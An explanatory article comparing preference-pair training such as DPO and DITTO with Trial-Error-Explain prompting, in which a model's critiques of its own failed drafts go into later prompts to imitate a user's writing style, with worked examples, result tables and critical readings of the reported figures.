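# Using a model's critiques of its own failed outputs as feedback in the prompt, compared with training on preference pairs

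## Learning from preference pairs and learning from text in the prompt

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the model's weights and all the text before it. Developers can change the output by changing the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers, or by changing the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to answer. Both approaches can use a failed output. Preference training pairs it with a better output to form a training example. In the prompt-based method, the model writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the output and how to change it, and the critique goes into later prompts.

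In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (also known as *Show, Don't Tell*), Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked people for samples of their own writing and gave them drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4 that they could edit or ignore. One task was an email to a friend about a recent film or TV show. GPT-4's draft, on *Inception*, opened with "I hope you're doing well!", praised a "mind-bending thriller" and closed with "Take care". The participant kept almost nothing of it. Their email had the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" and was a single breathless paragraph with no greeting or sign-off, an actor's name in lower case and a "lol".

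A developer can store the two emails as a preference pair, which is two outputs for one task with a label saying which is better. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to write text like the participant's email and less likely to write text like the draft. Alternatively, the developer can show the model both emails, have it write a note on the differences, and put that note in the prompt the next time this person needs an email. For example, the model might write, "No greeting or sign-off. One paragraph, not several. React to the film instead of reviewing it, and use slang." The participant's email is the reference, the text the model should have matched, and the note is a reference-based critique.

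Language models can adapt to examples and instructions in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Its simplest form, few-shot prompting, puts several of the user's emails above the new task without commentary. This helps, but Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4 still wrote in its own style with seven of an author's texts in its prompt. They suspected that habits from its earlier training were too strong for examples alone to undo.

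### From a pair to a change in the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on the participant's email. It adjusts the weights to make each word of the email more probable, given the task and the words before it, and doesn't use the stiff draft.

Training on preference pairs can use the model's failed draft. The established method had three steps. Developers first fine-tuned a model on good examples. They then collected people's choices between pairs of outputs and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training directly on the pairs could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.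 Most of the work discussed here uses this method, known as DPO.

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Let r(x, y) be the hidden quality of output y for task x. The probability that people prefer output y_w to output y_l is then σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Now take the model that best trades quality against drift. Its form is known: it multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales everything to sum to one, with β setting the strength of the drift penalty. The rescaling constant is a sum over every possible output, far too expensive to compute. But the formula also works backwards, giving r in terms of the model's own probabilities plus that constant, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference in quality between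 two outputs for the same task. The constant cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it made before training. (Papers call this copy the reference model, which is unrelated to a reference text such as the participant's email.) Δ(y) is the log-probability ratio of output y, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π_θ to its probability under π_ref. It measures how much training has changed the probability of that output.

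Suppose β is 0.1, and training has brought the log-probability ratio to +2 for the participant's email and −3 for the draft. The email is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the frozen copy, and the draft about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when both ratios were zero, so the model has made progress on this pair. If the two ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97.

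Each update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. A weighting factor makes the update larger when the model currently ranks the pair worse. In the worked example the factor is 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start of training and 0.62 if the model had ranked the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

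The label shows which email is better but not why, and the loss applies it to the whole text. Training therefore lowers the probability of the word "Inception" along with "I hope you're doing well!", although the choice of film was not the fault. The model can learn to separate the two only from more pairs, in which the films vary and the greetings recur. In a critique, the model can name the greeting as the fault, but the critique contains only what the model noticed and managed to put into words. A model trained on the full texts can also learn from habits of rhythm or punctuation that nobody has described.

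### Trial-and-error fine-tuning

DPO needs preference pairs, and one person won't label thousands of them. Shaikh and colleagues avoid the labeling by assuming that anything the user wrote is better than anything the model writes. A handful of the user's texts is then enough, because every draft the model generates can be paired with one of them. Their method, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), follows a pattern that Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, call trial-and-error fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, generates its own attempts, and is then trained to prefer the examples to its attempts. An unrelated method in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) is also called DITTO.

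In DITTO, the imitation stage is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts, with seven per author in the main tests. It stops early so that the model does not just memorise them. The model then writes ten drafts for each of the seven tasks, giving 70 failed drafts. Each is paired with the user's text for the same task, which is marked as the better one. DPO trains the model on these pairs, the improved model writes new drafts, and the cycle repeats.

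Shaikh and colleagues rank the user's texts first, the latest model version's drafts second, and the drafts of each earlier version below those. About 70% of each training batch pairs one of the user's texts with a draft from the latest version, and 20% pairs one with a draft from an earlier version. The remaining 10% pairs drafts from two different versions, with the later one treated as better. Without these last pairs, the model would learn only that all its own drafts are bad. It would then assign less probability to everything except the user's seven texts, which encourages memorising them. Ranking the drafts against each other lowers the probability of older drafts more than that of recent ones.

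That ranking assumes that the model improves every round, which the paper does not guarantee. In its experiments, the second round was slightly worse than the first, though the win rate had risen by about a third by the fourth. The method depends little on this assumption, since removing the pairs between versions lowered the win rate on one dataset only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Removing the comparisons between the user and earlier versions lowered it by 6.5 points, and generating all the drafts at the start, instead of afresh as the model changed, lowered it by almost 13. Replacing the frozen copy every round lowered it the most, to 45.8%.

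These figures come from an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two outputs is better. GPT-4 compared two candidates with a real text by the author and picked the candidate closer in style, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. A method's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The benchmark covered 20 authors, half of them students writing emails and blog posts and half journalists. The trained model was Mistral 7B, a small open model. In a second test, 16 people each supplied four texts and then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them.

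| Method | Student texts, LLM judge | News articles, LLM judge | 16 participants judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the user's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the user wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. Given texts by two people on the same topic, it picked the right author about 82% of the time, and language models tend to favour their own kind of prose. That bias would help GPT-4's outputs and hurt DITTO's, so it probably does not explain the result. The participants also ranked DITTO first. On the student texts, however, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant.

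The fourth row is the most relevant to critiques. Participants, many of them doctoral students familiar with prompting, wrote and revised their own instructions to GPT-4, and got slightly worse results than if they had simply pasted in their emails. People cannot easily describe their own style. With a written critique, the model describes it for them, using both the email and the failed draft.

For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues also trained on ordinary preference pairs. One of them labelled 500 pairs of drafts by the untuned model, but DPO on those pairs brought no improvement. The likely reason is that when both drafts are stiff, as in the film example, a label on the better one gives the model little information about how to write like the participant. Even when the model was first fine-tuned on the person's four texts, which brought its drafts closer to the right style, it took more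 than 500 labels to match DITTO. These results come from one person's data, and the researchers call them preliminary, but they suggest that the user's own text helped far more than the label attached to it.

Training has drawbacks that a prompt avoids. DITTO took 15 minutes per user, compared with two for supervised fine-tuning, and produced a separate adapter (a small set of weights added to the frozen model) for each user. The tuned models also lost some abilities. When asked for a program, they often answered "I have no idea how to write code", although removing the adapter fully restored the ability. The method also requires access to the weights, which the makers of many of the strongest models do not provide.

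The same three stages also work on tasks that don't involve imitating a style. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained agents (models that act through a series of steps) on online shopping, simulated science experiments and household chores. Their method, ETO, first trains the agent to imitate expert action sequences, then lets it attempt the tasks itself. The environment scores the expert's attempt and the agent's, and whichever scores higher is labelled as preferred. Ties are discarded. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ETO raised average reward over imitation alone from 63.1 to 67.4 on shopping, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on science tasks of a kind absent from training.

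### Feeding a model its own critique

In March 2023, two months before the DPO paper, two groups proposed keeping the weights fixed and giving the model feedback as text in the prompt. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then uses the feedback to rewrite it. The loop runs up to four times, and all earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Each prompt also includes a few examples to show the model that useful feedback points to particular phrases and proposes a particular change. Over seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Specific feedback mattered a great deal in some tasks. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

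Self-Refine uses a critique to revise the current draft. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps critiques for the next attempt. An actor model tries a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, that the actor reads when it tries again. In a text-based household simulation, an agent with this memory completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. The evaluator in that test used two crude rules, which triggered a reflection if the agent had repeated an action several times with the same result or had taken more than 30 steps.

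Shinn and colleagues compared two prompts on questions that required combining several documents. One contained the record of the model's last failed attempt, and the other added a written reflection on that attempt. The reflection raised the score by 8 percentage points. TICL, the method of Cho and colleagues, also puts failed drafts and critiques into the prompt, but the model sees the user's own text when it writes each critique.

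### Where a critique's information comes from

Self-Refine, Reflexion and TICL all put model-written criticism into a prompt, but the criticism is based on very different sources of information. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that the bottleneck is producing the feedback, more than acting on it. Many papers divide feedback into two kinds. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), for example, separates intrinsic feedback, which the model generates from what it already knows, from extrinsic feedback, which uses outside information. The outside sources differ enough to need separate treatment, which makes four kinds of feedback in all.

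A reference gives the model the right answer. With the *Tenet* email in the prompt, the model can see that it should remove the greeting and what the participant wrote instead. It can still misread the comparison, for example by mistaking the confusion about the plot for a feature of the participant's style.

For some tasks, a test or environment shows that an attempt failed, as when a program fails its tests or an agent ends the task without the object it was sent to find. This result is hard to dispute but gives little detail, and the model's explanation of the failure is still a guess. Reflexion works this way on many of its tasks, but there is no such test for a task like writing an email.

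A person can both judge an output and explain the judgment ("too formal, I'd never say that"), but doing so takes time and attention. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's feedback varies in how much it specifies: "wrong" alone doesn't identify the right answer, a correction does, and a choice between two outputs suits tasks with no single right answer. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) collected comments and direct edits from 30 people and tried storing the lessons both as notes in the prompt and as changes to the weights.

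A model that critiques its own output without outside feedback adds no new information. The critique can still help if spotting an error is easier than avoiding it, as it may be when a sentence is missing a keyword, but Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that unaided self-critique works on tasks in general.

The same four sources can also label preference pairs, so choosing a source is separate from choosing whether the feedback changes the weights or goes in the prompt. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses the last of these sources for training. A model compares two outputs against written principles and picks the better one.

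| Source | As the label on a preference pair | As a critique in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | DITTO: the user's text beats every draft | TICL |
| Test or environment | ETO: the higher reward wins | Reflexion |
| Person | The choices people make between outputs in ordinary preference training | The prompt notes of Wang and colleagues |
| Model alone | Constitutional AI, with written principles as a guide | Self-Refine |

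Mistaken feedback is easier to remove from a prompt than from a trained model. Someone can read a mistaken critique and delete it, but training on a mistaken preference label makes small changes to a great many of the model's weights, and nobody can find the mistake by reading them. Niu and colleagues therefore advise against lasting, large-scale changes to a model when the feedback is weak or the changes can't be undone.

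Kamoi and colleagues class some of the Reflexion experiments as unrealistic because the evaluator checked each attempt against the correct answer to the question the agent was about to retry. No one using the system would have that answer. The objection doesn't apply to using a user's old emails as references, since they answer earlier requests and the new email has no reference yet. But the critique then has to hold for a task it was not written about. For example, "Leave out the greeting" will still apply when the participant writes to a friend about a recipe, unlike a remark about the plot of *Tenet*.

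## How Trial-Error-Explain builds a prompt from failed drafts

TICL does its trial and error before the user requests any text. Cho and colleagues start with a few texts the user has already written and have a model attempt the same tasks. They collect the failed attempts and the model's critiques of them in one long prompt. When the user later needs an email, the model uses this prompt to write it in a single attempt. Self-Refine instead repeats its feedback loop for every output.

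The experiments used 12 texts for each author. Seven were used to build the prompt, two to choose its best version, and three for the final test.

### From one draft to the next

TICL keeps a list with one entry per text. Each entry (x, y, S) holds a task x, the user's own text y for that task, which is the reference, and a set S of the model's failed drafts with their critiques. Every S starts empty. The method then repeats these steps:

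1. Choose a task and take its whole entry out of the list.
2. Put the other six entries in a prompt and have the model write a draft for the chosen task.
3. Show the model this draft beside the reference. Have it write a critique and a yes/no verdict on whether the draft matches the reference in style.
4. If the verdict is "no", add the draft and its critique to the entry. If it is "yes", discard both.
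5. Put the entry back and go on to the next task.

In symbols, for task i and the current list D:

$$\tilde{y}_i \sim \pi_\theta\big(\mathcal{P}(x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i, S_i)\})\big), \qquad (e_i, v_i) \sim \pi_\theta\big(\mathcal{E}(y_i, \tilde{y}_i)\big)$$

Here ỹ is the draft, e the critique and v the verdict. P is the prompt template for writing and E the one for criticising. The same model π_θ does both, and its weights θ never change while the sets S grow.

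The reference is left out of the prompt in step 1 because the model could otherwise copy the user's email, and a copy wouldn't show the model's faults. The model's earlier drafts for the same task must also be left out, along with their critiques, because the critiques describe the reference and may quote it.

Cho and colleagues modelled each part of this procedure on a stage of trial-and-error fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes DITTO.

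| Stage | DITTO | TICL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the user | Supervised fine-tuning on the seven texts | The other six texts in the prompt |
| Produce failures | Ten drafts for each of the seven tasks, then an update | One draft for one task, then an update |
| Decide what counts as a failure | Every draft ranks below the user's text | The model gives a verdict on each draft |
| Learn from failures | DPO changes the weights | The draft and its critique go into the prompt |
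| Result | An adapter for each user | A prompt for each user |

TICL differs most from DITTO in having the model judge whether each draft is bad enough to include in the prompt as a negative example. Cho and colleagues discard the other drafts because a good draft labelled "bad" would add noise, and because every stored draft lengthens the prompt. The prompt therefore depends on the model's judgement, and a wrong judgement can discard a useful failure or store a good draft as a bad one.

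### The critique prompt

In the template for step 3, Cho and colleagues cast the model as an editor and give it the task, the user's text and the draft. They ask it to point out features of the user's style that are missing from the draft, under eight headings: length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction (word choice). They tell it to leave out content, with "NOT" in capitals, to use as few words as possible, and to give specific examples of how to edit the draft.

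These restrictions suit a critique that the model will reread while working on other tasks. Remarks on one email's content would not apply to the next. A long critique would take up space in every later prompt. If it didn't have to suggest concrete edits, the model might write "make it more casual", which applies to many users and doesn't specify what casual means for this one.

The model writes the critique before its "yes" or "no" verdict. Because text is generated in order, the verdict can draw on the differences the model has just listed. By default the model criticises its own drafts, but Cho and colleagues allow for another model, or some combination of programs, to do this instead.

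### Two rounds of an invented example

Suppose that a user named Dana writes very short emails. The table follows TICL through two of Dana's seven texts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ask Priya next door to water the tomatoes until Sunday | Tell Sam that dinner is at 8 because Mum's train is late, and ask for chairs |
| Dana's text | "Priya! Away till Sunday. Could you do the tomatoes?? Key's under the frog. x" | "Sam! Dinner's at 8 now. Mum's train, obviously. Bring the big chairs?? x" |
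| Model's draft | "Hi Priya, I hope you're well! I'll be away until Sunday and was wondering whether you could water my tomatoes. Best wishes, Dana" | "Sam! Dinner has moved to 8 because Mum's train is running late. Could you bring some chairs?? Let me know if that's a problem. x" |
| Critique | "Open with the name and '!'; cut 'I hope you're well'. Use fragments ('Away till Sunday'). End requests with '??'. Sign off 'x', no name." | "Cut the closing offer. Give the reason as its own fragment: 'Mum's train, obviously.'" |
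| Verdict | No | No |

When the model drafts the email to Priya, its prompt contains Dana's six other emails and no critiques, and the model uses its usual greeting and sign-off. The critique of this draft doesn't mention the key under the frog, although that is an obvious difference between the two emails, because the key is part of the email's content rather than its style.

In round 2, the prompt includes the email to Priya, the failed draft and the critique. In its draft of Sam's email, the model now gets the opening, question marks and sign-off right, but it still explains too much and closes with a polite offer. The new critique can address those habits. Both failures are now in the list. On the next pass, the model will attempt the email to Priya again, with the lesson from Sam's email in its prompt and its first attempt at Priya's email left out.

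If the model had drafted both emails before any update to the prompt, the one to Sam would probably have begun "Hi Sam, I hope you're well!", and the critique would have repeated the one from round 1. Cho and colleagues found that drafting for all the texts at once produced several drafts with the same faults, so they update the prompt after every draft.

Repetition among failed drafts does much less harm in training than in a prompt. Shaikh and colleagues found that using ten drafts per text instead of two raised DITTO's win rate by about a fifth and made the results more consistent across users. In training, a tenth draft with the same stiff greeting changes the weights slightly without making the model larger, but in a prompt it takes up as much room as the first and adds little information.

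### The finished prompt

The writing template opens with "You are a stylistically consistent writer" and presents the user's texts as the model's own. It gives each task, followed by the user's text under the heading "Your Writing" and any failed drafts under the heading "Stylistically Inconsistent Writing", with a critique after each draft. Each failed draft therefore appears close to the text it should have resembled, which makes it easier for the model to compare them.

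The new task comes last in the prompt, with instructions to match the user's texts, avoid the faults found in the failed drafts and pay attention to the same eight features. The model then writes its answer without further drafting or analysis.

Cho and colleagues go through the seven texts four times. At regular intervals, they test the current prompt on two validation texts that aren't used to build it, and an LLM judge picks the version that does best. They do this because a longer prompt can be worse if the later critiques are wrong or repetitive. More training can also make results worse. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO's results began to decline after more than six rounds, probably because the model was overfitting to its few examples. Testing prompts on only two validation texts is a rough safeguard, since one version may beat another by luck.

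### Length and cost

Seven texts and four passes give 28 drafts, so the prompt can hold at most 28 failures and 28 critiques. If the user's texts and the drafts are each ℓ words long and the critiques average c words, the longest possible prompt has about 7ℓ + 28(ℓ + c) words, not counting tasks and instructions. For 60-word emails with 30-word critiques, that is roughly 2,900 words, compared with 420 for the user's emails alone. Some of the students' tasks called for essays of about 500 words. With 60-word critiques, the maximum for those would be about 19,000 words, or 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and companies charge for). The prompt is shorter if some drafts get a verdict of "yes" or if an early version of the prompt is chosen.

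Building the prompt takes up to 56 calls to the model, half for drafts and half for critiques, plus the validation runs. This happens only once, but the model has to process the whole finished prompt every time it writes something, even a two-line email. Cho and colleagues accept that this makes TICL more expensive to use than a fine-tuned model, and suggest prompt caching as a remedy. With caching, the company running the model saves the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. TICL's finished prompt suits this well, since only the task at the end changes.

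How much caching saves depends on how often the user writes. At the December 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a 25,000-token prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20 cents without caching. With caching, the first request costs 25 cents and each later request costs half a cent. But the standard cache expires after five minutes without use, so someone who sends one email in the morning and another after lunch would pay 25 cents for each, 5 cents more than without caching. OpenAI offers a cache that lasts at least 12 hours. Saving the prompt there costs 2.5 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs at most a tenth of the normal price. Ten emails over a working day would then cost at most 3.4 times the normal price of processing the prompt once, instead of ten times.

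Caching helps less while the prompt is being built, because each step holds out a different text and each new failure is added beside its reference, often in the middle of the prompt. The model must then reprocess everything after the first change.

TICL also needs a separate prompt for each user, or even for each kind of task. Cho and colleagues suggest compressing the prompts, or finding a way to apply the style information while the model generates text, but they tested neither idea.

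In return, TICL works with models that only their developers can train. This advantage is growing for OpenAI's models because the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to a notice that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

### Where smaller models fail

Cho and colleagues also tried TICL with two smaller models, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini, and got poor results. Both models kept writing in the style of the drafts under the "inconsistent" headings. The researchers concluded that these models could not tell the good examples from the bad ones, and that TICL works only with models that understand long prompts well. They describe the experiments as preliminary and give no scores.

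The prompt's contents help explain the failure. At its largest, the prompt contains 35 complete texts, 28 of them failed drafts by the model itself. Only the headings and critiques mark these drafts as examples to avoid. A model that picks up the style of the texts in its prompt but gives too little weight to their labels will tend to return to its usual style.

The DPO loss distinguishes between the two texts directly, so it doesn't depend on the model processing a label correctly. This may be why DITTO worked with Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the two models that failed with TICL.

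Verbal warnings can also fail in training when the loss does not make this distinction. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The models then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on such code without the warnings and 16.7% at baseline. The paper attributes this to the models learning which code tends to follow a warning, rather than learning to avoid that code. The parallel to TICL is loose, because TICL keeps the weights fixed and larger models do make use of its labels.

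Prompt length may not be the only problem. When Cho and colleagues tested possible judges, they gave each one five texts by a student and asked which of two further texts the same student had written. GPT-4o was right almost 90% of the time and GPT-4o mini 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that recognizes style this poorly would struggle to learn from the failed drafts even in a short prompt, and its own critiques would probably miss a lot. Having a stronger model write the critiques would fix the critiques, but the weaker model would still struggle to learn from the drafts. A trial with very short texts could help separate weak style recognition from trouble with long prompts, but Cho and colleagues do not report one.

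Training can also improve a model's use of feedback in its prompt. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* tests models by putting a user's past feedback in the prompt and varying it so that any candidate response could be the one the user would prefer. Models without special training struggled to work out the preferences, and the researchers found fine-tuning "almost necessary" for using the feedback. Their improved models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, which suggests that small models can learn at least part of what TICL requires.

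## How well Trial-Error-Explain imitated twenty writers

The main tests of TICL used two large models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues took ten writers from each of the two public collections that Shaikh and colleagues had used to test DITTO. CMCC contains students' emails and essays on controversial topics, and CCAT contains news articles.

One student task was to write an essay of about 500 words on whether a school had invaded anyone's privacy by acting on a Myspace post about a planned shooting. Each news task was to complete a real article from its opening sentence.

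Each method generated five texts for each of a writer's three test tasks, and GPT-4o judged them. For each comparison, GPT-4o read five of the seven texts the methods had learned from, then two candidates, and chose the candidate closer in style. The rival candidate was either DITTO's output or the writer's own text for that task. Against the writer's own text, a win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4o could not tell the imitation from the original.

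Besides few-shot prompting, Cho and colleagues tested two other prompting methods. In one, the model first wrote a guide to the user's style from the seven texts, then used both the guide and the texts. In the other, called OPRO, the model repeatedly rewrote a general instruction using the scores of earlier versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Model and method | Against DITTO, students | Against DITTO, news | Against the writer, students | Against the writer, news |
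|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task alone | 9.0 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, style guide | 41.0 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o, OPRO | 3.0 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude, task alone | 12.0 | 54.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude, few-shot | 74.0 | 86.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude, style guide | 71.5 | 90.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
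| Claude, OPRO | 2.0 | 23.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | – | – | 25.0 | 10.0 |

TICL has the highest figure for each model in every column. Its win rate against the real writers was 10 or 11 points higher than few-shot prompting's on the student texts, but only 2.5 or 3.5 points higher on news. Each win rate comes from 300 comparisons, which cover only three tasks per writer. Even if the comparisons were independent, chance would typically shift a win rate near 50% by about 3 points. Cho and colleagues report all four gains as statistically significant, but the two on news are small enough to doubt.

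Some of the reported averages are also wrong. Based on the results for individual students, TICL with Claude averages a 60% win rate against the writer, not 54.5%. Three of TICL's other seven reported averages are also lower than the individual results imply. With Claude, TICL's gains over few-shot prompting were uneven. The win rate rose for seven of the ten students, stayed the same for two, and fell from 40% to 15% for one. Two students gained 50 points each, which accounts for most of the average improvement. The gains were steadier with GPT-4o, where the win rate rose for eight students and fell for none.

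The style guide is a useful comparison because the model wrote it from the user's texts, under the same eight headings as TICL's critiques, but without a failed draft to compare them with. On the student texts, it raised Claude's score by half a point and lowered GPT-4o's by 9 points. Describing how someone writes seems to help less than describing how the model's attempt falls short of that style, although TICL also had the advantage of using two further texts to choose its prompt.

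OPRO did worse still, and its texts lost every comparison with the real writers. It produced advice that fits thousands of people, such as "Respond with rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary", and its final prompt included none of the user's writing.

### The comparison with training

TICL won 76.6% of its comparisons with DITTO on average, but this is weak evidence that a prompt can beat a change to the weights, because DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o or Claude. With only the seven texts in its prompt, Claude beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons on student texts and 86.5% on news, and TICL added about 5 points to each figure. On news, Claude won 54% of the time without seeing any of the journalist's work. Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the CCAT news articles were in Claude's training data, so they did most of their further analysis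 on the student texts.

The judge's instructions probably hurt DITTO too. Cho and colleagues told the judge to mark down odd or incoherent text, such as repetition or random signatures. DITTO's essay on the Myspace post ended "Sincely, ID# 20123452", where the student had written "Thanks for your time, ID # 20". A user would also object to that ending, but it is more a sign of an unstable small model than of a method that learns style badly. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers rejected DITTO outputs with repetition or stray formatting markers and generated new ones until they had five usable texts per task.

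On news, Shaikh and colleagues had found DITTO far ahead of GPT-4 prompted with examples, but in these tests GPT-4o prompted with examples beat DITTO three times out of four. The newer model, the different judging prompt and the choice of writers may all have contributed to the difference, so the ranking of the two approaches depends a lot on the set-up. Mistral 7B is the only model on which researchers have tried both TICL and DITTO, and TICL failed on it.

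Studies with human judges suggest that training can do much better than DITTO did here. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and graduates and students of creative writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors, and expert readers compared the results blind. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations for style, with an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 means no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the ratio rose to 8.16, and they estimated a 74% chance that an expert would choose the model's text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal, with experts preferring the human text in 82.7% of cases with prompting and the model's text in 62% after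 fine-tuning.

People who know the writer reach a similar verdict. In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues had participants chat for three minutes with either an acquaintance or a model imitating that acquaintance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the acquaintance's messages and given a searchable memory of their life, convinced participants that it was the acquaintance in 44.4% of chats. The best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, convinced them in 25.0%, and GPT-4o in 5.4%. Real acquaintances convinced them in 70.5%.

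Neither comparison gave the two approaches equal data. The fine-tuned models learned from whole books or long message histories, while the prompted models in *IMPersona* saw one conversation of 15 to 38 messages. With 500 training examples, the small Llama model only matched Claude, at 25.4%. Training seems to have the advantage when a person has written a lot. Nobody has compared TICL and training on the same strong model with only seven texts.

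### What the critiques contributed

The comparison with few-shot prompting is a better test of TICL because the model stays the same. Cho and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the win rate against the student writers.

| Version of TICL | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.0% | 54.5% |
| No user texts in the prompt for the first drafts | 28.5% | 52.0% |
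| No critiques | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Final prompt, instead of the best on the validation texts | 22.5% | 54.0% |
| No failed drafts or critiques (few-shot prompting) | 21.0% | 43.5% |

With Claude, the complete method gained 11 points over few-shot prompting, and removing the critiques eliminated 8.5 of those points. The paper's claim that explanations account for up to 77% of the improvement comes from these figures. If the complete method's true figure is 60%, as the individual results suggest, the share is closer to 85%.

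For GPT-4o, selecting the prompt version that did best on the validation texts mattered more than the critiques. Using the final prompt instead lost 8.5 of the 10 points gained, while removing the critiques lost 7.5. Those losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the two parts must depend on each other. Without the selection step, four passes of drafting and criticising left GPT-4o only 1.5 points ahead of few-shot prompting. Some of the material that accumulated in its prompt evidently made its output worse, and the critiques helped much only when the researchers could stop at a good version. Claude lost only half a point without the selection step.

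Failed drafts without critiques added 2.5 points for each model, which is within the range of chance. One possible explanation is that a model can't easily tell which features to avoid from a stiff draft labelled "inconsistent". Experiments on other kinds of task have found much less benefit from explanations. Cho and colleagues did not test critiques without the drafts. This would be worth trying because the drafts take up most of the prompt, and a critique such as "cut the closing offer" makes sense on its own.

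Two further experiments swapped material between the models. In the first, each model wrote its own drafts but the other model criticised them. GPT-4o went from 31% to 32.5% and Claude from 54.5% to 55%, neither a significant change. Apparently, both models could find much the same differences between a draft and the user's text when they had the two side by side. Cho and colleagues instead attribute Claude's better results to its greater skill at writing from examples.

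In the second experiment, each model wrote from the other's finished prompt, which contained the other's failed drafts and critiques of them. GPT-4o fell to 18.3% and Claude to 42.5%, both below their scores with the user's texts alone, though Claude by only a point. A warning about "additionally" doesn't help a model that never writes it, and it takes up space that could have gone to a fault the model does have. The selection step had also favored prompts that suited the other model. Similarly, Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO, which trains the model, did worse with drafts from an earlier state of the model than with fresh ones. A user who moves to a new model would therefore need to build a new prompt.

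The wording of the outputs gives some idea of what the models learned. Compared with few-shot prompting, TICL made GPT-4o use "so why" and "honestly" significantly more often, and "additionally" and "therefore" less. In the essay on the Myspace post, the student asked, "Did the school harm the person who was going to do the shooting? No." GPT-4o wrote of "the fundamental duty of any educational institution" with few-shot prompting, while with TICL it wrote that expecting privacy "is a bit ironic, don't you think?"

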